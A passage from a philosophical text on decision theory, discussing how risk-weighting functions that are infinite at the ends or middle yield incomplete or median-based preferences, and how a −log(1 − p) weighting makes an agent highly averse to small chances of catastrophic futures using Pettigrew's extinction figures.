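The function r can also be infinite at both ends, in which case the agent can't compare two options when one has the better best outcome and the other has the better worst outcome, so its preferences are incomplete. If the infinite weight is in the middle, the agent ranks options by their medians and uses the other outcomes to break ties. It therefore prefers a 49% chance of 100 to a 1% chance of 100, while a plain median maximiser is indifferent. This tie-breaking achieves what Manski wanted from his list of further quantiles, and it also takes the size of the other outcomes into account.

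Ties between worst outcomes are probably common in large decisions, since almost any policy leaves some tiny chance of the worst imaginable future. An agent with r(p) = −log(1 − p) is still extremely cautious in these cases, because it values halving the probability of that future equally whether the probability starts at 50% or at one in a billion. With Pettigrew's numbers, raising the chance of extinction makes both long futures less likely by the same proportion, and the lower risk of misery matters about 100,000 times as much to this agent as the lower chance of the happy future.
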